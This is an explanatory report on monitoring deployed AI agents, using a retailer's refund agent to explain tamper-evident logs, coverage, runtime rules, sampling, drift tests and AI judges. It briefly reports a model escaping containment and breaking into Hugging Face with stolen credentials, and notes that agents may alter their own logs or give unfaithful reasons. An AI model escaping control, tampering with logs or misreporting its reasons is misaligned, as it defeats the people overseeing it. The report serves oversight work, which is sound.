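Even a registered agent may reach a system without going through the tool that writes the log if it can run code or use a browser. Hemingway recounts an extreme case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out of its containment, used stolen credentials and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's own investigation documented about 17,600 actions over five days. To guard against unlogged actions, the retailer can have the payment service keep its own log and accept requests by only one route.

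People can alter records too, and so can an agent with write access to its own log. One protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. If someone edits entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. The retailer has to store the latest fingerprint where the people who run the agent cannot reach it, or they could recompute the whole chain. The method does not reveal entries that were false from the start, or actions that nobody logged.

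A complete and unaltered trace may still mislead a reviewer about why the agent acted. Agents often write out reasons for their decisions, but these may not be the actual reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. If the refund agent rejects a claim and cites a blurred photo, the retailer can rerun the case several times with only the customer's postcode changed. If the agent then usually pays, the photo was not the only reason for the rejection.

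### Measuring coverage

The retailer can express how complete its traces are as a fraction:

coverage = logged actions ÷ all actions.

Coverage is the share of the agent's actions that have a matching trace. The total number of actions must include those that nobody logged, so it has to come from a record that the agent does not write. For refunds, that record is the payment ledger. If the ledger lists 30,000 refunds from the agent's account in a month and 29,400 have a matching trace, coverage is 98%. The 600 refunds without a trace are worth about €24,000, at an average of €40 each.

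The team has to match the refunds one by one, using the payment reference. If it compared only the totals, it could miss the 600 refunds without a trace, because 600 traces of refunds that never went through would make both totals 30,000. The failed refunds also deserve attention, because the agent may have told those customers their money was coming.

Coverage of 98% can still be too low. The retailer wanted no more than 1% of refunds to go to people who were not entitled. Let *C* be the coverage and *p* the share of wrong refunds among the logged ones. The true share then lies between

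*pC* and *pC* + (1 − *C*).

With *p* = 0.5% and *C* = 98%, the range is 0.49% to 2.49%, so the retailer cannot show that it met the target. It also can't assume that the missing cases resemble the rest, because logging may well fail during crashes and unusually long conversations. But the ledger contains amounts and order numbers, so a program can still check the €200 limit for refunds without a trace, and staff can investigate those 600 cases individually.

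Other actions require other records.

| Action | Independent record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Payment ledger | Refunds from another account |
| Messages to customers | Mail and chat servers | Messages through an unapproved service |
| Reading customer records | Database access log | Reading from exported copies |
| Calls to the language model | Model company's invoices | The purpose of each call |
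| Handovers | Staff's queue of cases | Handovers the agent should have made |

The independent record may also be incomplete. The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping can account for this. If the traces contain *n*₁ actions, the independent record contains *n*₂, and *m* actions appear in both, the estimated total is *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. The traces' coverage is then *n*₁/*N* ≈ *m*/*n*₂, which is the share of the independent record that also appears in the traces. If 45,000 of the 50,000 reads in the database log have a match in the traces, estimated coverage is 90%, even though the log missed some reads too.

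The estimate assumes that the two records miss actions independently. If the agent sometimes works from an exported copy of the database, neither record includes those reads, and the true coverage is lower than 90%. For chatbots on personal phones, there is usually no second record, so a coverage report should list their coverage as "unknown".

### Privacy and confidentiality

A full trace may contain a customer's address, a photo of their kitchen or a remark about their health. It can also show how quickly each employee approves cases. EU data protection law lets organisations keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Business customers' contracts may also forbid showing their orders to outsiders. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running. That is a reason to record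 a lot at first, which is hard to reconcile with collecting as little as possible. *Statement 38* calls for authorised users to be able to delete completely any data that the model received or generated, but deleting the data can destroy evidence that the system departed from its intended purpose.

Aggregation protects customers' privacy better than the other remedies. The retailer could send the software company monthly counts of refunds by amount and product without identifying any customer. But the company could not tell from these counts whether two refunds of €150 went to the same order and together broke the €200 limit, or whether the system gave credit advice.

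Limiting access keeps the detail but lets fewer people see it. VDE report that, under the ISO draft, an organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs, and that outside parties must guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. The retailer could show reviewers a code instead of each customer's name, so they can still link claims from one account. But reviewers who cannot see addresses will not notice that refusals cluster in certain neighbourhoods. Someone with wider access has to compare refusals across neighbourhoods, which takes extra time and another qualified person.

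Short retention reduces the damage from a leak and is easy to automate, but it can make some checks impossible. For example, the retailer cannot apply its 90-day rule on repeated damage claims if it deletes everything after 30 days. Keeping different parts of the trace for different periods would help. The retailer might delete photos and messages after six months but keep dates, amounts, versions and coded account numbers for two years. It could then still compare the agent's refund rates over time, but it could not check conversations more than six months old against a new limit on what the agent may tell customers.

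## Detecting departures with rules, samples and statistical tests

Once the retailer has limits and traces, it can compare the traces with the limits. It can check every action against fixed rules, but for everything else it has to read samples of cases and watch its figures for changes.

### Rules checked on every action

Run-time verification means checking a system against a written specification while it runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists several tools that do this for AI agents. In one of them, AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a request to the payment service, the condition could be that the payment would bring total refunds on the order above €200, and the response could be to block the payment.

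Rules differ in how much information a program needs to apply them, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Some need only the current action, such as a ban on a particular tool. Others depend on earlier events, such as a requirement that money go to the card the order lookup returned. Timed rules, such as the retailer's rule on a third damage claim within 90 days, also limit how far back the program counts. This kind of checking cannot apply rules about the meaning of free text, such as the ban on credit advice.

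Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such rules on an agent serving a simulated airline's customers. The airline's tools carried out any correctly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, the booking data ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The researchers added four rules that read the database before each change and blocked forbidden changes. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and 750 further runs showed almost the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

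Nearly all of the gain came from one rule. It blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, whereas a rule on baggage was right in only 2 of 42 cases. A retailer therefore has to check its rules as well as its agent. It also has to decide what happens when a rule crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the request through, which avoids needless blocks, but a retailer would probably prefer to hold the payment.

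The source of the facts that a rule uses also matters. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules and lets them rely only on real tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own claims. Each check takes microseconds. Having a language model read the whole dialogue before each change instead made the simulated runs 74% longer on average.

The same rules can run on old traces. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a rule-based checker made identical decisions on all 2,975 tool calls whether it ran before each action, in simulation, or afterwards on the finished traces. The retailer can therefore test a new rule on last month's refunds and see what it would have blocked before letting it stop any payments.

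### Flight tests of a monitor for operating conditions

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested such rules in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) considers an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network looks for people in images from a camera under the aircraft.

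The aircraft could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. The network had tighter limits: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and a marked area of the airfield. The team set these limits using the available training images and engineering judgement. For example, a person seen from above 50 metres covers too few pixels.

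One monitor had four parts, which checked height, speed, camera angle and position. The height check subtracted the terrain's height from the altitude given by satellite positioning. A second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and number of edges to find images unlike those in the training data. A software switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor reported a problem.

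In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times at Cochstedt airport, with mannequins in place of people. On half of the flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587 by hand. Across all flights, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real mannequins) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of mannequins it detected) was 0.51. Within the limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

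The team's limits were evidently useful, since the network did much worse outside them. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence, because it depends on how many flights broke the limits and how badly. Even within the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so a monitor can establish that the network is operating in suitable conditions but not that it has detected everyone.

No one can calculate recall during a flight either, because that requires knowing whom the network missed. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with automated cars that may overlook a pedestrian. It suggests using indirect signs, such as the network's estimated uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

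For the last flight, the DLR team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the others, so a simple threshold would have separated them. This was only one kind of fault. The team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether the monitor could detect a problem but not whether the aircraft would respond safely.

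Such rules need to match the units and reference points of the data they check. In related work at DLR, Torens, Gupta and colleagues generated rules automatically from a model of an aircraft's limits and ran them on flight logs (*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*). They added warning bounds at 25 and 45 metres to alert a pilot before the aircraft left its limits. But the limits gave height in metres above ground, while the logs gave it in millimetres above sea level. A retailer could have a similar mismatch if its rule sets a limit of 200 and its payment service records that amount as 20,000 cents.

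Some conditions, such as cloudiness, had no sensor, and any sensor can fail. In either case, nobody can tell whether the aircraft is within its limits, so the researchers conclude that it cannot safely use the network. Similarly, the refund agent would hold a payment when the order date is missing.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose reviewers read 400 of the month's 40,000 cases, chosen at random, and find no departures. If the true share of departures is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^400. Setting this chance to 5% gives

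*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one departure more than 95% of the time. Since 0.75% of 40,000 is 300, the retailer can find no departures in its sample and still have about 300 a month. Dividing 3 by the number of cases sampled gives nearly the same bound and is easier to remember.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one departure when the rate is 0.1%, the team needs

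*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 cases.

That is about 250 hours of reading at five minutes a case. At this rate the agent makes 40 departures a month, and a sample of 400 cases would have only a 33% chance of containing any of them. The total number of cases hardly matters, so a clean sample of 400 gives almost the same bound on the departure rate for a shop with 4 million cases.

The team can pool samples from several months. Eight clean samples of 400 make 3,200 cases and lower the bound to about 0.09%, but this bound holds only if the agent, its customers and its limits stayed much the same throughout.

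The rate also remains very uncertain when reviewers find a few departures. Four in 400 gives an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%, so the team could not say whether the agent had met a 1% target. Reviewers also miss some departures, and if they recognise only 80% of those they read, the upper bound when they find none rises from 0.75% to 0.93%, or about 370 cases a month.

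### Sampling by risk

Reviewers find more departures if they read the cases where departures are most likely. The retailer could give each case a risk score based on, for example, the length of the conversation, a refund close to €200 or words related to credit.

Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 cases score as high-risk, and 3% of these are departures, compared with 0.1% of the other 38,000. There are then 98 departures in all. A simple random sample of 400 cases would contain about one departure. A sample of 200 high-risk and 200 ordinary cases would contain about six, nearly all of them high-risk, giving the team many more departures to learn from.

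The team has to correct for the uneven selection when it estimates the overall rate. Each high-risk case in the sample represents 10 cases (2,000 ÷ 200), and each ordinary one represents 190 (38,000 ÷ 200). Six high-risk departures and no ordinary ones give an estimate of 60 departures. A single ordinary departure would raise it to 250. The effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² ÷ Σ*a*², where *a* is the weight of each sampled case, is a common measure of the precision lost through uneven weights. Here it is about 221, so the 400 reviews estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 221 random ones would.

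Pinterest uses a more refined version to estimate what share of the content its users see breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection grows with its views and its risk score, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the result less precise but does not bias it. The system has run daily for over a year. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with other evidence. The AI model that labels the items also introduces errors.

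Part of the sample has to stay random because a risk score reflects the departures people already know about. If customers discover a new way to get a second refund through short, polite messages about cheap items, the score will rate those cases low, and a team that read only high-risk cases would never see them. In the example, finding no departures in 200 ordinary cases is still consistent with up to 565 departures among the 38,000, so the team might well move some reviews back to that group.

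The same reasoning applies to cases that another check has already approved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review the outputs an AI judge accepted as well as those it rejected, because the judge's criteria may not cover the relevant harm.

### Monitoring a rate over time

A team that checks its figures every day will eventually see an alarming one by chance. When nothing has changed, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm on average one day in 20. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 78.5%. Testing each day at 0.17% instead would reduce the 30-day chance to 5%, but the test would miss many small changes.

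Factories have long used cumulative sum charts, or CUSUM charts, for this problem. Instead of judging each day separately, the chart adds up the deviations:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*.

Here *x*ₜ is the measurement on day *t*, *m* is its normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. *S*ₜ is the running total, which starts at 0 and cannot become negative, and *h* is the alarm threshold.

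The retailer could apply the chart to the percentage of claims that customers abandon. Suppose this is normally 5.0%, with a daily standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. To detect a rise of 0.6 points, the retailer sets *k* to half of that, or 0.3 points; half is also the default in the statistics program JMP. It sets *h* to 3.0 points, or five standard deviations.

| Day | Abandoned claims, *x*ₜ (%) | *x*ₜ − *m* − *k* | *S*ₜ |
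|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 (alarm) |

No single day was high enough to set off an ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm when one value is more than three standard deviations from the average, in this case above 6.8%. This is why *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) recommends the CUSUM method mainly for gradual shifts, though it can also detect sudden ones faster.

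With these settings, a chart that watches for both rises and falls gives a false alarm once every 465 observations on average, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The retailer's chart watches only for rises, so it would give about half as many, or one every two and a half years. The calculation assumes that the days are independent and that their values follow a bell curve. Weekends and sales would violate these assumptions, so the retailer might have to compare Mondays with Mondays.

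Newer tests let the team check the results as often as it likes. They are called anytime-valid because their guarantees hold no matter when or why someone stops collecting data (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). One way to construct them is as a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong.

Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of cases are departures. The team starts with an imaginary stake of €1 and reads randomly chosen cases one at a time. It multiplies the stake by 3 for each departure and by about 0.98 for every other case. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 3% departure rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate (0.03 ÷ 0.01 and 0.97 ÷ 0.99). If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. Five departures in the first 100 cases would bring it to about €35 and justify an alarm.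 Four would bring it to about €11, and the team could read more cases. A test that allows this usually needs more data than a single test at a date fixed in advance.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports that researchers have already used tests of this family to monitor the accuracy, calibration and fairness of predictive models. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, describes a method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. The method raises an alarm when a model's average error since release is clearly higher than its error before release plus a tolerance. That average can respond slowly. After twelve months at 1% and one month at 5%, it is only 1.3%.

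All of these methods depend on someone choosing the right thing to measure. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a test reacts quickly to a change that affects the chosen measure but may hardly react to one that doesn't. The betting approach helps a little, because a team can change its bets on future cases as it learns more without losing the guarantee.

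### Changes in inputs and losses of performance

The easiest drift to detect is in a system's inputs, since the retailer sees every claim at once and needs no labels. But a change in inputs need not harm performance, and performance can fall while the inputs stay the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose two separate tests. One asks whether the inputs still follow the same distribution as before. The other asks whether

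*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*,

where *M*₀ is the model's performance at the start, *M*₁ its performance now, and *τ* the largest loss that users can accept.

In December, the refund agent might receive three times as many claims for glass ornaments. A test of the inputs would correctly detect a change, even if the agent judged ornaments as well as it judged vases. But if some customers started sending realistic AI-generated photos of damage, the agent would pay more false claims and the test would detect no change, because the messages, photos and amounts would still resemble last month's. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. In medicine, the same patient data may call for a different diagnosis when clinical guidelines change (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*).

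A model can also get worse on one measure of performance while staying steady on another. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the actual rates. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would then treat too many or too few patients, and a monitor that tracked only the ranking would not detect the problem.

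A system can change even when its inputs do not. In another study that Guan and colleagues cite, researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may be ordinary randomness, which the researchers could have separated from changes in the model by asking each question several times on both dates.

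A statistical test can detect a real change in the inputs but cannot identify its cause. Leest and colleagues imagine a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop, which triggers an alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. If an advertising campaign for older shoppers caused the drop, the team could ignore the alarm. If a competitor's sale had drawn the young customers away, the team would need to retrain the model, and if the data were faulty, they would need to repair the data. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the team also needs a dated list of campaigns, software releases and data errors. Without such knowledge, teams set thresholds badly, and staff who receive too many harmless alarms stop paying attention to them.

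Averages can hide a drop in accuracy that affects few people. If 2% of customers write in Polish and the agent's error rate for them rises from 1% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only 0.38 points. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across different kinds of patients has changed, even if the average has not. The test needs enough labels in every group, and they still list finding the affected groups as an open problem.

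### Late and missing labels

The performance test requires labels, which come from the warehouse's findings a week after the refunds. The retailer therefore cannot learn of today's mistakes until next week, and a CUSUM chart will take several more days to accumulate them.

The labels that arrive first can also be unrepresentative. Honest customers may return a broken lamp promptly, while dishonest ones delay or never send it. After ten days, the retailer might have labels for 60% of the refunds, most of them from honest customers, and the agent would look more accurate than it is. It is safer to compare each week's refunds at the same age, such as 30 days, and to report how many still have no label.

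Dolin and colleagues describe two ways to manage with few labels. One is to use a surrogate, a measure that is available sooner and tends to track the real outcome. Hospitals have used billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A surrogate may be inaccurate from the start, and it can become less accurate over time. The other is to choose which cases to label, for instance those where the model is least certain. Labeling uncertain cases finds problems faster but cannot reveal mistakes the model makes with confidence. Both proposals cover only predictive models, not generative AI, so they need some adaptation for an agent that writes its own messages.

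Written reports can also supply surrogates. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging AI's predictions. Local staff inspect the disagreements and return the confirmed results to the monitoring system. The language model can misread a report, so a disagreement calls for inspection but does not prove that the imaging AI was wrong.

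Zhang and colleagues combine many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. Suppose an AI judge marks 3.0% of all refunds as wrong. In a random sample of 400 refunds, it marks 3.5% as wrong, but careful staff find that only 2.0% are. The judge's figure in the sample is 1.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all refunds is

3.0% + (2.0% − 3.5%) = 1.5%.

The correction removes the judge's bias as long as the staff are right and the sample is random. This holds even for a poor judge, although the estimate is then less precise. Zhang and colleagues also turn this estimate into an anytime-valid test. The test still needs some true labels in every period, but a retailer that waits a week for the warehouse will have them only for older refunds.

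### Systems that change the outcomes they are judged by

A system's advice can change the outcomes used to judge it. Medical statisticians have known a version of this problem since at least the 1980s, in which a test result affects which patients get a biopsy and therefore whose diagnosis is confirmed. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines what the problem means for continuous monitoring, using the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

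Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return if nobody intervened. Doctors trust the model and arrange early appointments, which prevent half of these returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model's measured precision is 20% instead of 40%. The early appointments caused this drop, which could be mistaken for a decline in the model's performance.

One remedy is to assign early appointments at random, with known probabilities. The hospital then weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Without random assignment, it can estimate the probabilities from doctors' past decisions, but it must assume that the records include everything that influenced those decisions and that every kind of patient had some chance of either treatment. Doctors follow a better model more often, which makes the second assumption less likely to hold.

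Feng and colleagues compared several CUSUM procedures in twelve simulated settings, each with a sudden change in the patients' risk. The procedure that ignored the feedback detected the change fastest when risk changed for all patients, because its measured precision had already dropped when the hospital began using the model, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Of the procedures that corrected for feedback, the one that looked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients detected changes most reliably. Randomising helped only when the change affected patients on the less common treatment. The ranking may not hold in a real hospital, but the simulations show that the choice of procedure can matter a great deal.

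The refund agent could instead appear more accurate than it is. Suppose it asks for more photos in 1,000 doubtful claims a month, and 600 of those customers give up. If the retailer counts abandoned claims as false, most of the claims the agent doubted will be recorded as false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling loop, in which the model leads to decisions that confirm its own predictions.

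The retailer can find out by choosing 100 of the 1,000 doubtful claims at random, paying them without asking for extra photos, and having the warehouse inspect the goods. If 80 of the claims are genuine, about 800 of the 1,000 probably are too. At an average refund of €40, the 20 false claims in the trial would cost about €800.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical concerns can rule out experiments in which a hospital leaves a group of patients untreated for comparison. Where experiments are possible, a team can also test for feedback, that is, whether a model's predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a procedure that uses interventions to test this, and suggests repeating it because the answer may change, for example if doctors ignore a new model in its first year but follow it closely by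 its third.

### What each method misses

The retailer could run all of these checks and still miss departures. The table gives a case that each would probably overlook.

| Method | A case it would probably miss | What might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on every action | The agent misstates a customer's legal rights | Reading a sample of messages |
| Random sample of 400 | Twenty refunds in a month to one group of fraudsters | A rule that links accounts by card or address |
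| Sampling by risk alone | A new trick in cases with low scores | A random part in the sample |
| CUSUM chart | A fault that has existed since launch, which is part of the normal average | Comparison with a target or with human staff |
| Test of the inputs | A new model that decides the same claims differently | Running old claims through both models |
| Test of average performance | A loss confined to a small group | Results for each group, with enough labels |

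The random sample has an 82% chance of missing all twenty of those fraudulent refunds (0.99^20). Doubling the sample would only lower that to 67%, so a rule aimed at the pattern would be a much better use of the team's time.

Adding more methods helps less than it might seem, because most of them use the same list of limits and the same traces, so they miss the same unlogged actions. If the list doesn't mention gift recipients, reviewers may read a hundred cases in which the system refused one and mark every refusal as correct.

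The team can measure some of these gaps by planting test cases. It might add 20 invented claims, each containing a known departure, to the month's records and count how many its checks find. If the checks find 14, the detection rate for those kinds of departure is about 70%, with a wide margin of error. The team can only plant departures it has thought of, so the rate for unfamiliar ones is probably lower.

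## Using AI to analyse the records

Checking several of the refund agent's limits, such as the ban on credit advice, requires reading the trace, and the retailer's staff can read only a sample. A language model can read all 40,000 cases a month. It can flag traces in which the agent seems to have broken a written limit, group traces by content to reveal uses that nobody listed, and draft findings for a person to confirm. Most published tests concern flagging.

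### Building an AI judge

The retailer needs to give the AI judge a separate question for each limit that calls for judgement. The question for credit might be whether the agent recommended, compared or offered any way to borrow or pay later, with a note that a bare link to the page on payment plans does not count. The judge also needs the evidence to answer each question. To decide whether the agent promised something it could not deliver, for example, the judge needs to see what the agent's tools returned as well as the messages.

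AI judges seem to work best when asked narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of itemised criteria across 100 traces. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' labels with human labels on 200 coding-agent cases. The models agreed strongly with people on specific checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log.

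Next, the team needs a set of labelled cases, and at least two people should label each case independently. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people label the same 80 conversations with an ordering agent. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, yet one found 15 defects and the other nine. In most of the disagreements, one person had missed a defect, so discussing them improves the labels.

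The set must also contain enough departures. If 0.5% of cases are departures, a random sample of 400 contains about two, which is too few to measure what share the judge catches. The team can add departures from complaints, risk-based samples and planted cases. Departures that staff found easily may also be easy for the judge, so the measured share will probably be somewhat too high.

The team then runs the judge on the labelled cases and calculates its sensitivity, the share of departures it catches, and its specificity, the share of proper cases it passes. If the judge catches 90 of 100 departures, its sensitivity is 90%, give or take about 6 percentage points. If it passes 980 of 1,000 proper cases, its specificity is 98%, give or take about 0.9 points. Accuracy would be misleading when only 0.5% of cases are departures, because a judge that passed every case would be right 99.5% of the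 time.

Many judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, and the team chooses the threshold above which a case goes to a person. A lower threshold catches more departures but raises more false alarms. The team should choose the threshold using one part of the labelled set and measure sensitivity and specificity on the rest, because a threshold tuned to particular cases will look more accurate on them than on new ones.

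These measurements apply only to the version of the judge that the team tested. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violations caught differed by double digits between individual models. The company therefore retests its AI labeller on expert-labelled cases at every model update, and people check a random sample of each day's items.

The judge also needs rechecking when the agent's model changes, even if the judge itself stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two small models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for the first model's answers and 1.38 for the second's. Random guessing would give a sum of 1, so this judge was almost useless for the first model.

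### Why most flags are false

Suppose 200 of the month's 40,000 cases are departures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It catches 180 departures and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 796 (2%) of the 39,800 proper cases. Of the 976 cases it flags, only 180 (18%) are real departures.

Moving the threshold changes the balance. The middle row of the table shows this judge, and the other two rows show the possible results of a lower and a higher threshold.

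| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged | Real departures among them | Departures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 94% | 2,582 | 194 (8%) | 6 |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 976 | 180 (18%) | 20 |
| High | 70% | 99.7% | 259 | 140 (54%) | 60 |

The best row depends on how much harm a miss would do. The retailer might accept the low threshold for legal threats, where one missed letter could lead to a lawsuit, but would probably prefer the high one for unclear explanations.

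Most of the flags are false because proper cases are far more common than departures. If half the cases in a test set were departures, 98% of the same judge's flags would be right. A vendor's figure from such a test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the retailer will get. In a more extreme example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of items break a rule and the AI labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so about half of its flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms.

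Even though 82% of the cases it flags are false alarms, the judge saves staff a lot of work. They can find 180 departures by reading the 976 flagged cases, whereas they would expect to find about five in 976 cases chosen at random.

### Estimating the true rate

The retailer also wants to know how many departures there are in total. The judge flags 2.44% of cases (976 ÷ 40,000), almost five times the true rate of 0.5%. That flagged rate has two parts:

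flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add confidence intervals that allow for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. For the refund agent, it gives

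(0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 ÷ 0.88 = 0.5%,

which is the right answer. But suppose the team had measured the specificity as 98.5%. The formula would then give 0.0094 ÷ 0.885, or about 1.06%, and the team would report roughly 425 departures instead of 200. If it had measured 97.5%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

The specificity estimate can easily be off by half a point. With 1,000 labelled proper cases, its margin is 0.9 points, which allows estimates from below zero to about 1.5%. Narrowing that margin to a quarter of a point would take about 12,000 labelled proper cases. The formula is much more useful for common problems. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval 10 points wide, which is tolerable for a rate around 30% but useless for one around 0.5%.

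For rare departures, the retailer can avoid the problem by having staff read all the flagged cases. If they confirm 180 departures and the judge flags 90% of departures, there are about 180 ÷ 0.90 = 200 in total, whatever the judge's specificity. If the true sensitivity is between 84% and 96%, the estimate stays between about 188 and 214. This assumes that the staff's decisions are right and that the judge's sensitivity is the same on current cases as on the labelled set.

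The correction doesn't help if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 test conversations that Zhang, Wang and Lei studied, the automated check reported no failures, while human review found 23 defects. A retailer therefore needs human labels before it can conclude anything from a month without flags.

Labels from an old agent may also mislead. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of right and wrong cases changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In Fiedler's biology test, these differed between the two models, and a comparison corrected with one set of error rates for both ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

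### Combining many AI grades with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. The retailer's earlier correction of an AI judge's 3.0% to 1.5% was a simple case. A later version adds a tuning factor:

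estimate = *h* + *λ*(*j*ₐₗₗ − *j*ₛ),

where *h* is the rate that staff find in a random sample, *j*ₛ is the rate that the judge finds in the same sample, and *j*ₐₗₗ is the judge's rate in the remaining cases. The factor *λ* sets how much weight the judge gets. At *λ* = 1, the formula is the same as that earlier correction. At *λ* = 0, it ignores the judge and uses only the staff's labels. The tuned version chooses the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise.

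The judge's benefit depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 20% of the agent's explanations leave out something important, and a judge detects this with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. With 400 human labels alone, the margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points. Adding the judge's grades for the other 39,600 cases reduces it to about 2.7 points, which is what staff would achieve by labelling about 850 cases themselves.

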